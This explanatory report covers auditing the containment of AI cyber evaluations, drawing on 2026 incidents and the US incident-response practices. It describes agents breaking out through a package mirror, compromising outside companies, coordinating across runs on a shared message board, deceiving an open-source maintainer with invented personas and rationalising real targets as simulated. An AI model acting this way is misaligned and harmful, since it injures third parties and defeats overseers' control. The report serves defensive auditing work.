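# Auditing the containment of AI evaluations

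## What containment means in an AI evaluation

Companies that build large AI models test them before release, and some of the tests concern dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computers. In such an *evaluation*, the model gets a task, some tools and a computer, and evaluators measure how far it gets. The task may be a real attack except for its target, so evaluators run it in an environment that they intend to seal off from real systems. *Containment* means the controls that keep an agent under test from affecting anything outside the evaluation. In 2026 several of these environments failed and agents reached real organisations, so outsiders now have a reason to want containment checked. A *containment audit* examines, against stated criteria, whether the controls exist, whether they work, and whether someone would notice if they failed.

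### One run, from prompt to score

The usual cyber exercise is the capture-the-flag challenge, which Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes. Evaluators write a fictional scenario, tell the model that secret information (the flag) is on another machine on the network, and let it decide how to retrieve it. In one scenario, the model played an employee of a made-up company attacking that company's internal systems.

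A model by itself only produces text. The *harness* is the software that gives the model its task and tools and records what it does. It sends the task prompt, then repeatedly reads the model's reply, runs any command in it and returns the output. A model working in this loop is an *agent*. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) also counts memory and retries as parts of the harness, and notes that a poor harness can hide an ability the model has.

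The agent's commands and code run in a *sandbox*, an isolated computing environment that is typically a container (a walled-off portion of an operating system) or a virtual machine. In its technical report on a July 2026 incident, OpenAI describes a separate container for each run, with a command shell, Python, a browser and a way to install software.

The harness and the sandbox can be on opposite sides of the containment boundary. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, describes this division for its testing platform, Hawk, in *Sandbox Network Isolation*. The harness runs in a trusted process that calls the model and has open internet access. The sandbox is treated as untrusted. It has no key to the model, and by default it can reach only its sibling machines and a name server. An auditor who is told that "the evaluation has no internet access" should therefore ask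 whether this refers to the harness or the sandbox.

The target machines surround the sandbox. Inspect, the evaluation toolkit of the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), can create extra network hosts to serve as targets. Evaluators make the targets realistic because a test on a toy network would measure little. But as Anthropic notes, when the targets look real, a machine's appearance gives the model no clear sign that it has left the exercise.

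The agent may also need software that its sandbox lacks. It can install this software from a *package mirror*, an internal server that supplies copies of public software packages, without contacting the public registries directly.

The run ends when the agent submits an answer or uses up its budget of time, turns or tokens (the units of text a model reads and writes). A *grader* then decides whether the agent succeeded. If the answer is a flag, a program can check it by comparing two strings. Less clear-cut tasks need a human or a second model as judge, and Singapore AISI's *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026) warns that a model judge can be inconsistent from run to run. The run also leaves a log. In *SkillAudit* (2026), a framework for testing agent skills, the log records every tool call with its result, every file created, deleted or given new permissions,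 and every request to an external network with its response.

### Why the safeguards come off

A released model comes with monitoring and with classifiers that screen for misuse. In a *reduced-safeguard run*, evaluators test the model without these safeguards, because if a classifier blocked an attack, the test would measure the classifier rather than what the model could do for someone who bypassed it.

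Safeguards can be "reduced" to different degrees. The runs in Anthropic's disclosure had no classifiers or misuse monitoring, but the models kept their safety training. Anthropic sometimes also tests "helpful-only" versions, which lack that training. Anthropic says that running without the product's safeguards is safe only if the evaluation is appropriately contained, so containment has to prevent much of the harm that the safeguards prevent in the released product.

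Evaluators also try to get the strongest performance they can, a practice called *elicitation*. OpenAI cites a UK AISI test in which raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at the upper limit. It adds that a low success rate can still matter if attempts are cheap. Both are reasons to do many long runs. ExploitGym, a benchmark that asks agents to turn known software flaws into working attacks, has 898 tasks. *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (Siddik, 2026) lists 157 and 120 tasks solved as the strongest results on the benchmark, so most attempts left an agent with an unsolved problem and, often, budget left to try another approach.

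The exercise rewards persistence because the agent scores by finding a way through that somebody overlooked. A pass-or-fail grader cannot distinguish a weakness in the target from a weakness in the test environment. This behavior is not limited to cyber tasks. *FORALL-LEAN-AGENT for Auditable Reasoning in Formal Mathematics and Software Verification* (2026) describes a mathematics evaluation in which agents working on 26 of 86 audited tasks sent 425 requests to public code-hosting sites when they were supposed to be proving theorems, and the network control refused all of the requests.

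Rare events become likely when an evaluation is run enough times, and a small pilot without incidents is weak evidence that the full evaluation will be contained. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs and found six in which a model had gained access to a real organisation's systems, about one in 23,500. If runs were independent, a pilot of 500 runs at that rate would have about a 98% chance of including no such case. Runs are not independent (four of the six shared a scenario), so the true chance depends on which scenarios the pilot includes.

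### What containment covers, and what people confuse it with

UK AISI sorts isolation along three axes. *Tooling* isolation limits which tools the model can use and whether it can execute code. *Host* isolation stops it from escaping or compromising the machine that runs the sandbox. *Network* isolation controls what it can reach beyond that machine. *Scope* is the set of targets, actions and networks that the agent is authorised to use, and *egress* is any traffic or data leaving the evaluation environment. Containment enforces that scope. A prompt telling the agent to stay off the internet sets scope but doesn't enforce it. Some settings that look like controls also fail to enforce scope. In the mathematics evaluation, a deny list in the agent's settings had no effect once the agent ran in a mode that bypassed permission checks.

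Containment is separate from the model's own restraint, but the two are easy to confuse because either can produce a run in which nothing goes wrong. In the incidents Anthropic reported, one model stopped after concluding that its target was real, and an older one carried on. In both cases, the failed control was a network path that was open when the evaluators thought it was closed. Checking the internet paths before the runs began would have helped to expose the open path, whatever the models did afterwards. Restraint does reduce harm, and a developer may reasonably want it as an extra layer. But evaluators run these tests to find out how the model behaves, so an auditor who counts its good behaviour as a control is assuming part of what the tests are meant to establish.

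Containment differs from protecting the model's *weights*, the learned numbers that make up the model, because weight security protects the developer's property from theft, while containment protects everyone else from the agent. The two overlap where an agent might copy weights out, a channel that US agencies single out in guidance of October 2026, according to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*. An evaluation can protect the developer's systems and still fail at containment. Anthropic's affected evaluations ran on dedicated infrastructure with no access to its sensitive internal systems, but three outside organisations were still compromised.

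Benchmark designers also use "isolation" to mean protecting the validity of the score: the agent must not tamper with the grader or read the answers. According to the checklist in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (2026), they should run the grading code outside the agent's container and keep reference answers off its file system. These rules are sound, but an environment could follow all of them and still give the agent open internet access. *Benchmark Contamination* (2026) covers the July 2026 incident, in which containment failed but nobody has established whether any reported score was affected. It also describes a case in which answers reached the system under test through the benchmark's own public release, without any boundary failing. An agent that looks up a solution online both breaches containment and invalidates its score, which is probably why people confuse containment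 with score validity.

### What a containment audit examines

Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo (2026), in *AI Sandboxes*, offer a formal description of a test environment that helps to place the audit. (They use "sandbox" for the whole experiment, a wider sense than the one used here.) They break it into eight parts:

$$S = (U, E, B, C, M, I, A, R)$$

Here $U$ stands for whatever is being tested, $E$ for the modelled environment, $B$ for the boundary, $C$ for the inputs the experimenter can vary, $M$ for the monitors, $I$ for the means of intervening, $A$ for the preserved evidence and $R$ for the risk that remains. While an evaluation of the model is about $U$, a containment audit is mostly about $B$, $M$, $I$ and $A$, and its verdict is about $R$.

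In practice the work divides into four parts, and a short protocol that Siddik derives from the 2026 incidents fits them well.

- **Design:** whether someone has written down the objective and scope, and listed the tools, credentials and egress paths.
- **Configuration:** whether the environment as built matches that design, which means testing the paths before the run.
- **Operation:** whether the network records and transcripts survive, and whether anyone looks at them while the agents are working.
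- **Response:** who can pause the run, who escalates and who tells the people affected.

A sandbox's configuration can easily differ from its design, and an auditor who reads only the design document would miss the difference. METR warns that its guarantees hold for one type of sandbox and do not automatically carry over to others, and that users should not assume a protective layer is active without checking the values in force.

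The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) holds that independent evaluations called audits need criteria for both the audit and the auditor, and it treats independence as foundational. Without stated criteria, nobody can fail the evaluation, so it is a review rather than an audit, though it may still be useful.

| Examination | Object | Question | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
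| Model evaluation | The model and its harness | What can it do? | Scores and transcripts |
| Penetration test | A system's defences at one time | Can a skilled attacker get through? | Weaknesses found |
| Incident investigation | A past event | What happened, and why? | Logs and preserved machines |
| Containment audit | The controls around an evaluation | Do they exist, work and visibly fail? | Designs, live settings, path tests, alerts, drills |

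A penetration test is the closest equivalent to a containment audit, and a good audit may well commission one. The security researcher Nicholas Carlini, quoted in Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations*, describes it as a standardised procedure with rules about whom to tell of a weakness and when. But if the testers fail to break out, the test shows only that they did not manage it with the skills and time they had. Their report need not cover whether an alarm would have gone off, or whether the person on call had the authority to stop the run. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, separates *confirmatory* assessments, which check how a developer did its own work and whether the conclusions follow, from *robustness* assessments, which apply the assessor's own methods. The Forum drew this distinction for claims about models, but it also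 applies to containment audits, which need some of each.

An incident investigation starts from known damage and takes its terms from the US agencies' guidance. The guidance defines a *control incident* as a significant uninstructed action by an agent that breaks the limits its operator set, and a *near-miss* as an event that carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of becoming a control incident but did not become one. The AI system is the source of a control incident, whereas in an ordinary cybersecurity incident the computer system is the target. If a hostile web page hijacks an agent, the agencies count the resulting action as instructed, so it is not a control incident. It is also arguably unclear whether the term covers an agent that attacks a real company because its prompt told it to attack and set no limit on where. Containment has failed in both cases if the action reaches a real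 system, so an audit has to look for *failure modes*, the distinct ways in which containment can stop working, whether or not the result would qualify as a control incident.

### The map an auditor needs

All of this requires knowing what connects to what. This report uses *evaluation topology* to mean the map of machines, services, credentials and network paths that an evaluation connects. The phrase has no settled technical definition. METR's documentation doesn't use it but describes a similar idea, specifying which services in a test can reach each other, which can reach the internet, and where the keys are.

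For the capture-the-flag run above, the map would show the harness, the sandbox, the targets, the mirror, the grader, the log store and every login that connects them. It would also show supporting systems that people rarely think of as part of the test. UK AISI's *Releasing AISI's Engineering Playbook* mentions some that large evaluations need, including a way to manage and audit calls to model providers. The map changes often because, according to UK AISI's *Inspect Cyber*, teams often rewrite extensive setup code for each new benchmark. Each rewrite can reopen a path that the last one had closed.

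The package mirror shows why listing a sandbox's direct connections is not enough. A sandbox with no direct route to the internet may still have a *transitive path*, a way out through a permitted service that can itself reach the internet. OpenAI set up its mirror to reduce direct external access, but in July 2026 the mirror became the agents' main way out.

The map should also include paths between runs. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation that helped investigate that incident, reports that OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents meant to be fully isolated from one another. About 1,200 of them nevertheless exchanged messages and files through the same shared mirror.

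## How containment failed in the evaluations of 2026

In the best-documented containment failure of 2026, agents got out through OpenAI's package mirror. In most of the year's other incidents, the agents already had internet access and didn't have to break anything. The cases are easiest to sort by what restricted the agent's access to the outside world. In a *broken boundary*, evaluators had built a restriction and agents got past it. In an *absent boundary*, evaluators wrongly believed a restriction was in place. In a case of *unenforced scope*, evaluators deliberately gave the agent internet access, and only its own restraint kept it to the task.

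An auditor can discover that a boundary is absent by trying once to open a web page, but finding a weak boundary takes a skilled attacker. To find unenforced scope, the auditor would compare what the agent can reach with what its task requires.

### OpenAI: a broken boundary

In July 2026 OpenAI was running the ExploitGym benchmark on two models: GPT-5.6 Sol, without the commercial version's safeguards, and a research model that it never meant to release. The sandboxes had no direct internet access. Between July 11 and July 13, agents in these runs compromised part of the production infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI, the research model was responsible for most of the activity.

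On July 9, an agent that had already taken control of the virtual machine around its sandbox tried to connect directly to the internet, and OpenAI's outbound network controls blocked it. The agent then got out through previously unknown flaws in the package mirror's software. A test that only tried direct connections from the sandbox would have passed, because it would not have checked the control that failed, which was the limit on what the mirror would fetch for an agent. A log of the mirror's outgoing requests would have shown the problem, because a package mirror has little reason to contact anything except package registries, and the first outside site that agents reached that July was a public bug tracker.

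Separation between runs had failed two months earlier. OpenAI had given its agents a shared login to the mirror so that they could install packages. Its timeline calls this a reader credential, but agents could also use it to upload files without exploiting any flaw. On May 12, an agent in a training run was missing a file and left a note on the mirror asking other agents to upload it. Other agents began to find such notes the next day, and over time agents came to use the mirror as a message board. An auditor could have caught this without hacking skill by using the agents' login to write a file from one sandbox and then looking for it from another.

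OpenAI had a chance to close both paths before the attack on Hugging Face. In late June agents gained administrator rights over the mirror, and on July 4 their activity knocked it offline. OpenAI rebuilt it, removed the shared login from new workloads and blocked the routes it knew to be vulnerable. On July 6, three attempts to reach outside addresses through the new mirror failed, and OpenAI resumed cyber evaluations the next day. Just after midnight on July 8, less than two days after the rebuild, an attempt succeeded, and later that day agents were exchanging messages again by a new method. A boundary test on July 6 could easily have passed, but the result would have been out of date by July 8.

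The message board made the breach worse because it made discoveries from one run available to the others. On July 10, an agent found 14 working Hugging Face user credentials in a public dataset and posted them on the board. A day later, the board also held credentials from Hugging Face's own production systems. The 198 tasks that no model had ever solved made up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Estimating the risk one run at a time would have produced a figure that was far too low, because the runs were no longer independent.

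Agents ran code on 41 of the production workers that serve Hugging Face's datasets, downloaded four private code repositories and gained administrator access to the company's server clusters. They went from a single worker to several clusters in less than 13 hours. They also used a customer's account at an unnamed storage service as a staging area and broke into another customer's container at Modal, a cloud provider, though Modal says its own platform was not compromised. On July 19, in separate activity, agents gained administrator control over part of OpenAI's own research infrastructure and created public entry points that may have exposed some of it to the internet. OpenAI reports no effect on its customers' data.

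### Irregular: an absent boundary

Irregular is a startup that leading AI companies hire to test their models' hacking abilities before release. In August, Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reported that models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had reached the internet and compromised outside organisations during Irregular's tests. The tests were supposed to run in sealed environments, but the environments had a live internet connection. Irregular stressed that this was not a sandbox escape, which is true only because the environments were not sealed.

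| Developer and model | Disclosure | What happened to outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.7 | July 30 | Agents attacked a real company with the fictional target's name, took credentials and reached a production database |
| Anthropic, Claude Mythos 5 | July 30 | A malicious software package ran on 15 real systems |
| Anthropic, internal research model | July 30 | The agent scanned about 9,000 targets and compromised one company's application |
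| OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol | By August 5 | The agent exploited a real website |
| Meta, Muse Spark 1.1 | By August 7 | The agent exploited a weakness at an undisclosed company |
| Anthropic, early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | September | The agent broke into third parties' systems |

In its July review, Anthropic found six runs that made up three incidents, the earliest in April. In its September assessment, it disclosed a fourth incident, from January, which brought the total to seven runs. Each run involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work. Anthropic also added to its account of the Opus 4.7 incident. In July, it had said that the model accessed a database with several hundred rows of production data. In September, it added that the model had downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.

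In the Mythos 5 incident, the model published its package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software, where it stayed for about an hour. One of the 15 systems that ran it belonged to a security company that had nothing to do with the exercise, and the agent went on to enter that company's database. A list of likely targets would not have included this company, so an auditor can't judge the possible harm of an open connection by asking only whom the agent might attack.

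Anthropic attributes the missing block on outgoing connections to a misunderstanding with Irregular. The prompt told the model that it had no internet access, so anyone who checked only the instructions would have missed the gap. Opening one outside page from the sandbox would have exposed it. Anthropic acknowledges in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had been relying largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment itself.

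Less is public about the other developers' cases. Simon Willison, a software developer who tracks such incidents on his blog, quotes OpenAI's explanation that the name of a fictional target matched a real domain and the model attacked the real website as if it belonged to the exercise (Willison, 2026). CyberScoop names GPT-5.6 Sol among the models that Irregular tested. EDRM's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment configuration and evidence* (2026) says Meta confirmed that its evaluator's misconfiguration had given Muse Spark 1.1 internet access and that the model had exploited a weakness in another company. The Information first reported the more serious claim that the model altered the company's internal environment, and EDRM distinguishes this claim from what Meta confirmed.

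*UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*, in The Indian Express, also lists Google and the Chinese developer Moonshot AI among companies that have disclosed undesired behaviour by their agents. The list does not show whether a boundary broke, was missing or was left open on purpose, so neither case can be classified here yet.

Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* traces the incidents to a single scenario, which tested whether a model could help a malicious employee reach sensitive data at a medium-sized company. Irregular's engineers invented a company name, and their initial check missed a little-known real domain that matched it. The instructions gave the agent both the name and the internal addresses of the simulated target. In most runs the agent stayed inside the simulation, but in a handful it targeted the real domain and reached it through the open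 connection. Irregular maintains that all the later disclosures concern the same underlying issue that its customer first disclosed on July 30.

This account fits the Opus 4.7 incident and OpenAI's case well, but it fits Anthropic's other incidents badly. Anthropic says that each of its three July incidents had a different scenario, and neither the package on PyPI nor the scan of 9,000 targets depended on a matching name. The cases have the internet connection in common, and Irregular grants that most of the issues it found came from internet access controls. Someone who thought the matching name was the cause would add a better name check and leave the connection open.

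Irregular also says that some of its evaluations need controlled internet access to be realistic, and that it usually has 48 to 72 hours to deliver results. A supplier working that quickly, with some environments online and others offline, could easily lose track of which kind a client thinks it is using. This is a guess at how the misunderstanding arose, but it is consistent with Irregular's plan to document each challenge's setup and assumptions with its customers.

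### UK AISI: unenforced scope

UK AISI deliberately gave the agents in its evaluation open internet access so that they could download tools, and it switched off the developers' cyber classifiers. The evaluation compared two *cyber ranges*, simulated networks for attack exercises, in 122 runs across seven models. Between July 25 and July 28, agents in 10 of the runs took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, according to UK AISI's *Incident Report*.

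Seventeen of these actions came from Mythos 5 and two from a single run of GPT-5.6 Sol. That implies nine affected runs out of 43 for Mythos 5, or about one in five, and one out of 35 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's July review found about one run in 23,500. The two figures measure different things, since UK AISI allowed internet access in every run and sometimes misconfigured the task, but the gap suggests that an incident rate from one environment may not hold in another.

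In the most serious case, an agent running Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project on GitHub. It invented several people to pressure the project's maintainer, who refused the code. Agents also sent messages and files to real people and tried to plant instructions that other AI systems might follow. UK AISI found no real-world harm from these incidents, but it adds that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided, and that this depended on human vigilance.

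One agent left public messages on GitHub offering to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and reused accounts and files from the earlier run. Agents in separate runs at OpenAI had communicated through an internal service, but these agents used the public internet, so a check of the internal services would have missed it. Anthropic reports no such coordination in its own incidents, where each agent worked alone. Separation between runs can therefore fail when a boundary is broken or when scope is unenforced, and an auditor has to test separation between runs independently of the route to the outside.

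No agent broke out of UK AISI's sandbox. The sandbox lacked restrictions on which sites the agents could reach and what they could do there. The agents needed network access to download tools, but it also let them create accounts and write to strangers, and their instructions did not forbid this. UK AISI already used fine-grained network controls in all its other evaluations. It had judged the risk of open access acceptable for earlier models and, by its own account, did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved. An auditor could have found the problem by reviewing documents and asking who had last approved the access, for which model, and which sites the task needed.

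UK AISI calls the agents' actions unsanctioned, but it had given them few explicit limits, so people could disagree about whether this was a control incident.

### How investigators found the failures

No check before the runs exposed any of these failures. In OpenAI's case, the victim, Hugging Face, noticed first and disclosed an intrusion on July 16. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. After an alert on its systems on July 19, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files that its agents had stored in an outside account. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials in response to the attack. Its investigators had also found an OpenAI hostname and the same outside account. Neither company had been able to connect the two investigations from its own records.

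Anthropic found its incidents by reading transcripts. OpenAI's disclosure prompted the review, which began on July 23 and had identified three incidents by the next day. The two victims that Anthropic reached had not detected anything. To save time, Anthropic had used an AI agent to search the transcripts, and the search missed a set of runs that also had internet access. Staff noticed the omission in August while assembling material for METR. The missing set contained the January incident, which brought the total to four. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as public addresses, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts it flagged. The wider search found the same four incidents and no others of similar severity.

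The missed set shows a basic weakness of transcript review, which depends on a complete list of runs. Irregular adds that ordinary monitoring tools flag almost everything in cyber evaluations, because the transcripts consist largely of attacks. The real incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 of Irregular's advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of turns. The model's own reasoning can also mislead a human or automated reviewer when it describes a real company as part of a simulation.

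UK AISI discovered its containment failure through network monitoring, three days after the activity began. On the morning of July 28, a general security alert flagged data leaving through Tor, a network that disguises where traffic comes from. Staff terminated all the runs within an hour, then read the transcripts to establish what the agents had done. Network records are useful here because they show a connection regardless of what the model writes about it. But the alert depended on the agent using an unusual route, and the activity might have continued for longer if the agent had kept to ordinary web connections.

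| Failure mode | Control that failed | Evidence that would have shown it | How people found out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broken boundary (OpenAI) | Limits on the package mirror; separation between runs | The mirror's outgoing requests; a file written in one sandbox and read in another | Hugging Face's forensics, matched with OpenAI's |
| Absent boundary (Irregular's environments) | Block on outgoing connections | One connection attempt from the sandbox | Anthropic's transcript review |
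| Unenforced scope (UK AISI) | Limits on destinations and actions | A comparison of permitted access with the access the task needed | Network monitoring |

When Anthropic checked its recent internal evaluations in August, it found that models had used various sandbox misconfigurations, none of which led to a compromise outside the sandbox. Some of these cases may well be near-misses, and an auditor who asks only for a list of incidents would not see them.

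### Operational failure or alignment failure

People who agree on these facts still disagree about what kind of failure they show. An *operational* failure is a fault in how people set up and ran the test, while an *alignment* failure means the model does not reliably act as its developers intend or respect its limits. If the incidents were purely operational, evaluators could correct the configuration and carry on much as before, but if alignment contributed, they must expect the next agent to exploit any gap they leave too.

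In its July post, Anthropic initially described the incidents as closer to a harness and operational failure than to an alignment failure. The prompt had told the models that they had no internet access, the task was to attack something, and the models' written reasoning kept describing real systems as simulated. Anthropic was also somewhat reassured that the most recent of the three models had stopped when it concluded that its target was real.

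By August 31 Anthropic had changed its position and described a failure of operational security together with two alignment issues. One was *motivated reasoning*, meaning that the models may have interpreted evidence that the internet was real in whatever way let them keep treating it as a simulation. The other was *recklessness*, a willingness to take harmful actions for the sake of a narrow task. In September Anthropic also conceded that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude said about them.

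Experiments support the September assessment. Anthropic restarted Mythos 5 from chosen points in the transcripts and edited the evidence it saw. When the edits made it clearer that the environment was real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but acted much as before, and only unambiguous evidence made it stop. Anthropic also showed individual tool outputs to fresh instances of Mythos 5 without the earlier context. These instances were much more likely to interpret the outputs as signs of a real system than the model had been during the incident. The evidence was apparently clear enough, but something about being deep in the task changed how the model interpreted it.

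These replays also weaken the encouraging part of the July post. When Anthropic reran the research model that had stopped its attack, the model continued on most other trajectories, so the original stop may have been luck. Opus 4.7's behaviour better supports the operational view. It had recognised that the company was real and assumed it was in scope, and it attacked significantly less often when Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. Clearer instructions would probably have helped there.

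OpenAI's summary of its own incident describes the agents' actions as misaligned with the goals of their tasks. The company's technical report traces part of the problem to training. During part of one training run that contributed to the research model, agents probed infrastructure outside their task increasingly often, and training had sometimes rewarded them for it. But preliminary tests found that the tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold with the harness and system prompt used in ChatGPT. Training seems to have produced the tendency, and the test setup had a very large effect on how often it appeared.

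Anthropic tested the role of training more directly by deliberately training a model on 80 environments in which models had cheated or could cheat to earn rewards. In simulations, this model was inclined to break out of its sandbox and attack outside infrastructure, while Anthropic's production models did not misbehave to the same degree. This makes flawed training a plausible cause, although Anthropic does not claim it is the only one. Its later search found no single root cause for the reasoning Mythos 5 displayed.

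Irregular still leans towards the operational reading. The real domain in its scenario lacked several common security practices and most frontier models could break into it easily, so Irregular thinks the case provides little evidence about any particular model's capabilities or behaviour. That is reasonable for capabilities, but the claim about behaviour has become harder to defend since October 23, when Anthropic published an analysis of the UK AISI incident. Kumari's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* reports that in replays from one point in the transcript, Mythos 5 began the GitHub attack 83% of the time, against 0–13% for three other models. The scenario was different from Irregular's, but such a large gap between models in similar conditions is hard to attribute to the configuration.

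UK AISI published its own investigation, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), on the same day. The researchers rebuilt the original evaluation as a simulation and compared the model's actions with its answers when questioned. Mythos 5 frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. It also frequently gave invalid reasons for concluding that its targets were simulated. These problems were most prominent in Mythos 5, but the researchers found similar results in models from other developers. UK AISI had already reported in September that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks of this kind in simulations more often than OpenAI's earlier models did.

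Anthropic found that unambiguous evidence made Mythos 5 stop in the PyPI scenario, but in UK AISI's experiments, according to The Indian Express, the attack rate did not fall even when researchers edited the model's summary of its progress to state that the target was a real person with no connection to the evaluation. The scenarios differ, and the teams may have set different thresholds for what counts as unambiguous. A model that calls its surroundings simulated is also correct in any such replay, so its behaviour there may not carry over to the real internet. Järviniemi and colleagues nevertheless recommend that evaluators treat undesired behaviour as important evidence of an alignment failure even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. This seems right, given that models attacked real systems in July while producing the same kind of reasoning.

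The model's contribution varied with the failure mode. OpenAI's agents had to attack software to get out, so it would be odd to call that a configuration error. In Irregular's environments, the opening existed before the agent did anything. Anthropic still believes that its incidents would not have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended, but once the connection was open, the model's conduct affected how much damage followed. At UK AISI, people had deliberately allowed open access, but the model chose to deceive a maintainer.

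An auditor can learn from the dispute without settling it. UK AISI (2026) makes a strong case for an alignment failure, but also holds that evaluation environments must prevent harm whether or not models behave as expected. The alignment findings change the kind of agent that the boundary has to contain. In Anthropic's incidents, agents worked for up to 34 hours on a task, and in most of the incidents the agent had a written justification for continuing.

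## Which standards and rules an auditor can use

No recognised standard for containment audits appears to exist. In late 2026 an auditor can work from one detailed government document, one developer's rules for its outside testers, and many security standards written for other purposes. Neither the EU's AI Act nor New York's law on frontier models requires developers to have their evaluation environments audited. An auditor therefore has to assemble criteria and agree them with the client before starting, and the client can refuse any of them.

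### What would make a standard recognised

ISO and IEC, which publish many international technical standards, define a standard as a document that the interested parties agree on by consensus and a recognised body approves. Many documents that meet this definition contain only advice, so an audit needs three more things. The requirements must be testable, meaning that two competent auditors examining the same environment would usually reach the same answer. A conformity procedure must set out what evidence the auditor collects and what happens when a requirement is not met. Somebody must also decide who is competent to audit, so that unqualified people cannot sell certificates.

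The payment card companies' joint council publishes a data security standard, PCI DSS, with a testing procedure for each requirement, and qualifies the assessors who report on compliance. One requirement is close to what containment needs. A company that separates its card systems from the rest of its network must run a penetration test on that separation at least once a year and after any change to it. An assessor can ask for the test report, compare its date with the date of the last change, and record a pass or a fail. PCI DSS was written by the industry rather than a government, and the card companies enforce it through their contracts. AI developers could in principle use contracts to enforce a containment standard on the firms that test their models.

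The Frontier Model Forum says its guidance on outside assessment describes what its member companies do or are considering, and that prescribed standards "do not exist at this time". It also reports that few organisations can assess frontier models rigorously and securely, and that accreditation for assessors is at an early stage. The guidance covers assessments of models and their safeguards. Evaluation environments are more specialised, so auditors for them are unlikely to be easier to find.

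### The ten US practices

The closest thing to a standard is *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, which three US agencies published on October 16, 2026. They are NIST (the national standards institute), the NSA (the intelligence agency that also secures government systems) and CISA (the civilian cybersecurity agency). "Super intelligence" (SI) here means AI. A recent executive order tells federal agencies to use the new term, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.

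The agencies wrote the practices mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that CISA especially has in mind unreleased agents with reduced safeguards, a description that closely fits the 2026 evaluations. *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) calls the document the federal government's most detailed guidance on securing sandboxes for AI tests. The document has five stages.

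| Stage | Key practices | What the agencies ask operators to do |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Technical controls; 2. Readiness of staff and organisation | Limit access, use infrastructure once, restrict the network, test the controls, run drills, bring in outside auditors |
| Detect | 3. Monitoring; 4. Protection of the monitors | Watch the model, harness, host and network; keep agents away from the logs; place decoys that reveal an agent outside its bounds |
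| Respond | 5. Evidence; 6. Shutdown | Preserve weights, environments and logs; stop affected runs; pause similar agents; revoke credentials |
| Recover | 7. Verified containment before restart | Rebuild from known-good copies, confirm that each control works, record the decision |
| Report | 8. Affected parties; 9. Government; 10. The public | Notify everyone whose systems the agent compromised, meet legal duties, share incidents and near-misses |

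The full definition of a control incident makes it clearer which of the year's cases qualify. An agent's uninstructed action counts if it compromises "explicit or implicit" policies, so an incident can occur even if the operator wrote down few rules. UK AISI had set its agents few explicit limits, but it plainly did not expect them to deceive a software maintainer. NIST, NSA and CISA also give the example of an agent exploiting a misconfiguration that a person introduced by mistake, which would seem to cover the open internet connection in Irregular's environments. An incident does not need an outside victim, and the agencies add that near-misses can expose weak controls.

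Only significant uninstructed actions count, but the agencies have no scale for significance. They ask each organisation to set its own severity criteria, and they list severity scoring as an area for future work. Two companies could therefore both follow the practices and classify the same event differently.

#### Outside auditors and restarts

Practice 2.4 recommends that organisations partner with independent external auditors and evaluators. According to The Vanguard USA, the auditors would assess the protocols for control, monitoring and incident detection, which is most of what a containment audit examines. National Law Review's summary of the reporting stage also calls independent forensic auditing advisable, but neither recommendation obliges anyone to hire an auditor.

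It is also unclear who would qualify as an auditor. Johnson reports that critics think Anthropic and OpenAI depend too heavily on a few little-known research organisations, such as METR and Redwood Research. Johnson asks on the critics' behalf why the companies do not use established cybersecurity or incident-response firms. An incident-response firm knows how to examine a compromised network, while METR has more experience of how agents behave over a long task. An accreditation scheme would have to specify how much of each skill an auditor needs.

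The agencies are most specific about restarts. An operator should rebuild from verified copies of the weights, harness code, container images and tool settings, and should patch or report any weakness that the agent exploited. According to National Law Review, the operator should then confirm that the monitors, logging, egress allowlists (lists of the only permitted destinations), shutdown mechanisms and permission limits work. The operator should also check that the strengthened controls would have caught the incident, for instance by replaying what the agent did. Finally, it should record the decision to resume and the risk it has accepted. If the incident happened during training, the recovery must not reinforce the behaviour or make it harder to detect.

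OpenAI's experience in July suggests these steps are necessary but may not be enough. Its rebuilt package mirror would probably have passed a replay of the agents' earlier steps, but agents still got out within two days. Replay tests a control against the last attack, so an auditor who relies on it needs a separate reason to think the next agent won't find another way out.

Senior leaders should allow a run to start or resume only if they are satisfied with the level of risk. One risk assessment can cover several runs, which is reasonable when the model and environment stay the same. But an assessment can go out of date when the models change, as UK AISI's approval of open internet access showed. An auditor should therefore ask which models an assessment covers as well as which runs.

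#### Whether anyone could fail

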